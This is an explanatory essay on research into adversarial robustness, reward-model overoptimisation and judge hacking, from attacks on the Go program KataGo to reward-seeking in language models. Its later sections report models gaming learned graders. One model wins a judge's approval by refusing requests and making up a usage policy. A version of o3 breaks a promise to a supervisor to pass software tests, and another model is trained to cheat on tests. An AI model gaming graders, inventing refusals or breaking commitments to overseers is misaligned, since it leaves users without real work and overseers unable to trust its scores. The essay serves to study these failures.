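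Fort defends the comparison between vision and values. He argues that in both cases people are trying to pass on a function locked inside the human brain, and that their crude methods work extremely well on average but leave failures that a deliberate search can find. He is more pessimistic than Simplicia about adversarial training, which he describes as patching mistakes one at a time. That is too harsh, because networks trained this way also resist attacks on pictures they have never seen, though further gains are as hard to get as he suggests. Fort concludes that researchers will have to solve the problem in vision on the way to aligning AI, since vision is the easier case. Turner's argument implies that they may not have to, because an agent that never searches for options that fool its own judgement doesn't need that judgement to be robust.

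### Where images and plans differ

An attack on an image has to stay within its perturbation budget, but a system searching for a plan has no such limit. If it is looking for a way to cure a disease, it may consider any plan it can describe.

The best optimistic reply is that designers can impose a limit of their own. Simplicia notes that when companies train language models on human ratings, they often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If π<sub>0</sub>(x) is the probability that the original model gives output x, π is the trained model and r(x) is the score from the reward model (the network that predicts human ratings), training tries to maximise

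E<sub>π</sub>[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

The second term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π(x) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose an absurd output had a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> in the original model, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above everything else. With β = 0.5, its probability rises to about 5 × 10<sup>−22</sup>, still negligible. With β = 0.1, the solution produces it almost every time. The protection therefore weakens as designers lower β to push harder for a high score. Real training reinforces only outputs that the model has actually tried, so it might miss this one even at β = 0.1.

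The penalty can also discourage a brilliant new plan as much as an absurd one, because both may be equally improbable under the original model. An optimist in the discussion of Grace's essay suggested retraining the system's model of what is normal as it explores, much as people learn to plan for unfamiliar futures. Designers can also choose where to allow a search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned judge that directly supplies its training signal. The risk is lower if the system is trained towards a goal largely independent of the judge's output, as it might be when the judge only inspects the system's internal workings.

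Adversarial training works on images because people know the right label in advance. A slightly altered panda, for example, is still a panda. When training explores new territory, such as a strange plan, people may have no reliable label to give. A standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and learns to feed the security cameras a false picture. The people watching the screens see a safe diamond, so they rate the outcome as good, and more ratings of the same kind only reinforce the mistake. Faces are an unusually easy case, because a picture that everyone takes for a face is unlikely to conceal anything worse. Even when people know all the facts, their moral judgement may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) argues that it works best very close to ordinary experience and that outside it "our morals fail massively".

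Simplicia answers that a few well-chosen labels can help a great deal. In one experiment, a game-playing agent trained on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have named that failure in advance, and he expects thousands like it in large models. The remedy depends on someone noticing that two rules fit the data. But people may not need to rank strange outcomes. If they can teach a system to recognise that a plan is unfamiliar or irreversible and to stop and ask, they need only label the boundary at which it should stop, which is roughly what Christiano hoped for with his wide margin.

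Asking people helps only if they are hard to fool. Fort believes that no tiny change to a picture could make a person with time to look mistake a cat for a rocket. But plans found by a search can use arguments, flattery and false evidence. According to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's document about how it wants its AI, Claude, to behave, there is little reason to think that human preferences would survive a powerful search any better than learned ones. If so, even a perfect copy of human judgement would be unsafe to maximise. A reader of *The Standard Analogy* also observed that a system can resemble people closely without being good, since people with great power over others have often treated them terribly.

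The same 2026 essay gives a hopeful answer. Suppose a correct account of morality takes 100 bits, and each person has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about each bit. The chance that a given person has them all right is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. If eleven such people vote on every bit, the majority has about a 97% chance of being right about all 100. In this way, a model that learns from the writing of millions of people could judge better than nearly any of them. The essay also points out that companies already use language models in place of human raters, sometimes with better results, which would be hard to explain if the models' grasp of human values were a shallow illusion.

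The vote works only because the errors are independent. If the same trick deceives every voter, adding voters doesn't help, and a search for high scores would favour such tricks. The success of AI raters has a similar limit, because everyday use doesn't involve a search strong enough to find the worst errors. *Terrified Comments* raises the possibility that the mistake is running arbitrarily powerful searches at all, whether the judge is a person or a machine.

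## Tests on systems that act or judge

Tests of Go programs and reward models are more relevant to the argument about values than tests of image classifiers. A Go program acts on its own judgement, and a reward model's scores determine how another system learns to act, while an image classifier does nothing with its labels.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, the rules settle who has won, so nobody has to agree on what a good outcome is. The best programs are far stronger than any person, and they learn by playing against themselves, which might lead them to find and fix their own weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond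 to any position but not the network's parameters, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo played without the rule but examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

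Although the adversary beats KataGo, it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo's skill in ordinary games gave it little protection in the rare positions that a specialised opponent could steer it into. Human experts have since learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined that defence and tried two more. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary trained against the latest version of the program and the program then trained against the adversary. This is close to what Christiano recommended when he said to train on whatever inputs cause failures. They also built a program around a vision transformer, a different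 kind of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | New trick that wins a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
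| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of training worked against the attack used in that round. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. A person who understands one version can defend against the others about as easily, but the program seems to have learned particular rings without learning the general idea.

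The defences did make attacks take more computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Looking further ahead also tended to help KataGo, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument more search makes things worse. This is probably because KataGo looks ahead using the real rules of Go, so its search can reveal that a promising move loses stones. A system that searches for the plan with the highest learned score gets no such correction unless it has another way to find out how the plan would go.

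### How optimising a score lowers quality

Unlike games, essays and advice have no rules that determine success, so developers train language models to get high scores from a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of answers changes during this training. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

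The researchers then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The other, called best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, the gain R in the gold score fits these curves:

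best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion, if the formula held that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

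Ordinary noise would not produce the fall. Suppose the score is s = v + e, as before, where merit v and error e are independent, normally distributed and average zero. Then the expected merit of an answer with score s is

E[v | s] = s · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

This always increases with s, so although noise makes selection less effective, choosing a higher score never makes the result worse on average. Since quality did fall, the errors must sometimes be very large or must grow in the direction of optimisation. Squiggles would have this effect, but so would a simple bias, such as a preference for long answers.

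Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour did not improve the trade-off. It only had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written marking criteria, a model's true score on a separate set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the training score climbed to 72%. But an imperfect score does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by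 the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly.

### More data, larger judges and adversarial training

More human ratings raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the allowed divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 billion raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. It also means that K should grow no faster than the logarithm of the data, because optimising harder than that risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

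The proof assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the quality of others, which is too pessimistic for networks that generalise. Even so, the predicted shape accounted for 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores in these experiments.

Larger judges can be harder to fool. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a judge thought their solution was correct. The judge did not see the right answer. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, training against three judges from the Qwen2.5 family gave these results:

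| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted after 101–150 steps | Model's accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge prevented the collapse in accuracy, but the model still learned to get nearly half of its wrong answers accepted. Size also mattered less across model families, and a 7-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo-2 family ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers. These results come from small models on one kind of task, with only two to four training runs for each pairing.

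Much larger reward models have flaws too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They targeted three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the targeted model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the test pairs respectively. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

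Bukharin and colleagues then applied adversarial training to smaller reward models. They added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The process took three times as much computing power as the standard one.

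But the attack only finds errors on which two reward models disagree. If both wrongly give the same answer a high score, that answer never enters the training data. The vote among people with independent moral errors had the same weakness.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against another. Their attacks made up to 512 small edits to a bad answer until it outscored a good one. Training on a mixture of attacks cut the success rate of misspellings and similar crude edits from 93% to 63%. Natural-looking word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, though they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Training against edits also did not reliably protect against inserted sentences.

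The benefit to the language models trained on these scores was modest. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the model trained on the more robust scores 46.5% of the time and the model trained on ordinary scores 42.5%. Collecting fresh human ratings as the language model changes is closer to Christiano's proposal. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each repetition helps less than the last.

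### Larger language models and longer reasoning

Developers also train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can still get around that training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several families of models on classification tasks and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust to adversarial inputs. Adversarial training worked with fewer examples on larger models but required more computing power.

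Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. When defenders multiplied the computing power they spent on adversarial training, attackers could keep up by multiplying theirs by a smaller factor. However, the trend across sizes suggested that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models and adversarial training both continued to grow. That is more encouraging for Christiano than the results at any one size, but it relies on extrapolating beyond the sizes tested.

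Longer reasoning has helped judges on standard tests, but it is less clear how much it helps once another model trains against them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the scores of the language model gpt-oss-120b as the true ones and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges scored at once and others reasoned first. As usual, models trained against the judges that scored at once got better and then worse, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and more reasoning by the judge improved the results further.

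The researchers read the answers and found that these models had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b too. In a typical answer, the model refused the request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and then declared the refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing. There, a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Google's much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash.

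The result also weakens the evidence from other experiments that use one model as the standard of truth. If the gold judge shares a flaw with the judge in training, exploiting that flaw looks like an improvement. Only human readers noticed the problem here, and they could because the answers were obviously useless.

### Systems that learn to please the grader

In all these cases, optimisation finds places where a learned judgement is wrong. A system can also understand exactly what people want and pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that adapt their behaviour to what they expect a grader, such as a reward model, a test or a monitoring system, to reward. It distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, the use of a particular trick to get a high score. A model might skip difficult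 software tests out of habit, with no concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker might behave well as long as good behaviour scores well.

If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model expected the grader to reward. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other read the reverse. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that everyone else shares them.

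The copies were then given a programming task that required a certain tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

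To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on software tests. On one question of style, the average difference between the copies was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. An increase is expected if the method measures reward-seeking.

In one transcript chosen as an illustration, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. But it reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and it broke the promise. Its understanding of what the leadership wanted was already accurate, so improving that understanding would not have prevented this.

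Training can correct a squiggle once someone finds an input on which the learned judgement is wrong, but this remedy may not work on reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets full marks on every graded input, however varied the inputs are, so training has nothing to correct. Punishing bad behaviour may only teach it more precisely what graders check. It may behave differently from a well-intentioned model only when the grader is absent, is mistaken or no longer has any power over it. The two problems can also compound each other, since a reward-seeker can exploit a squiggle in the grader to get a high score.

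The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so failing to detect reward-seeking in another model would be only weak evidence that it was absent. Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.
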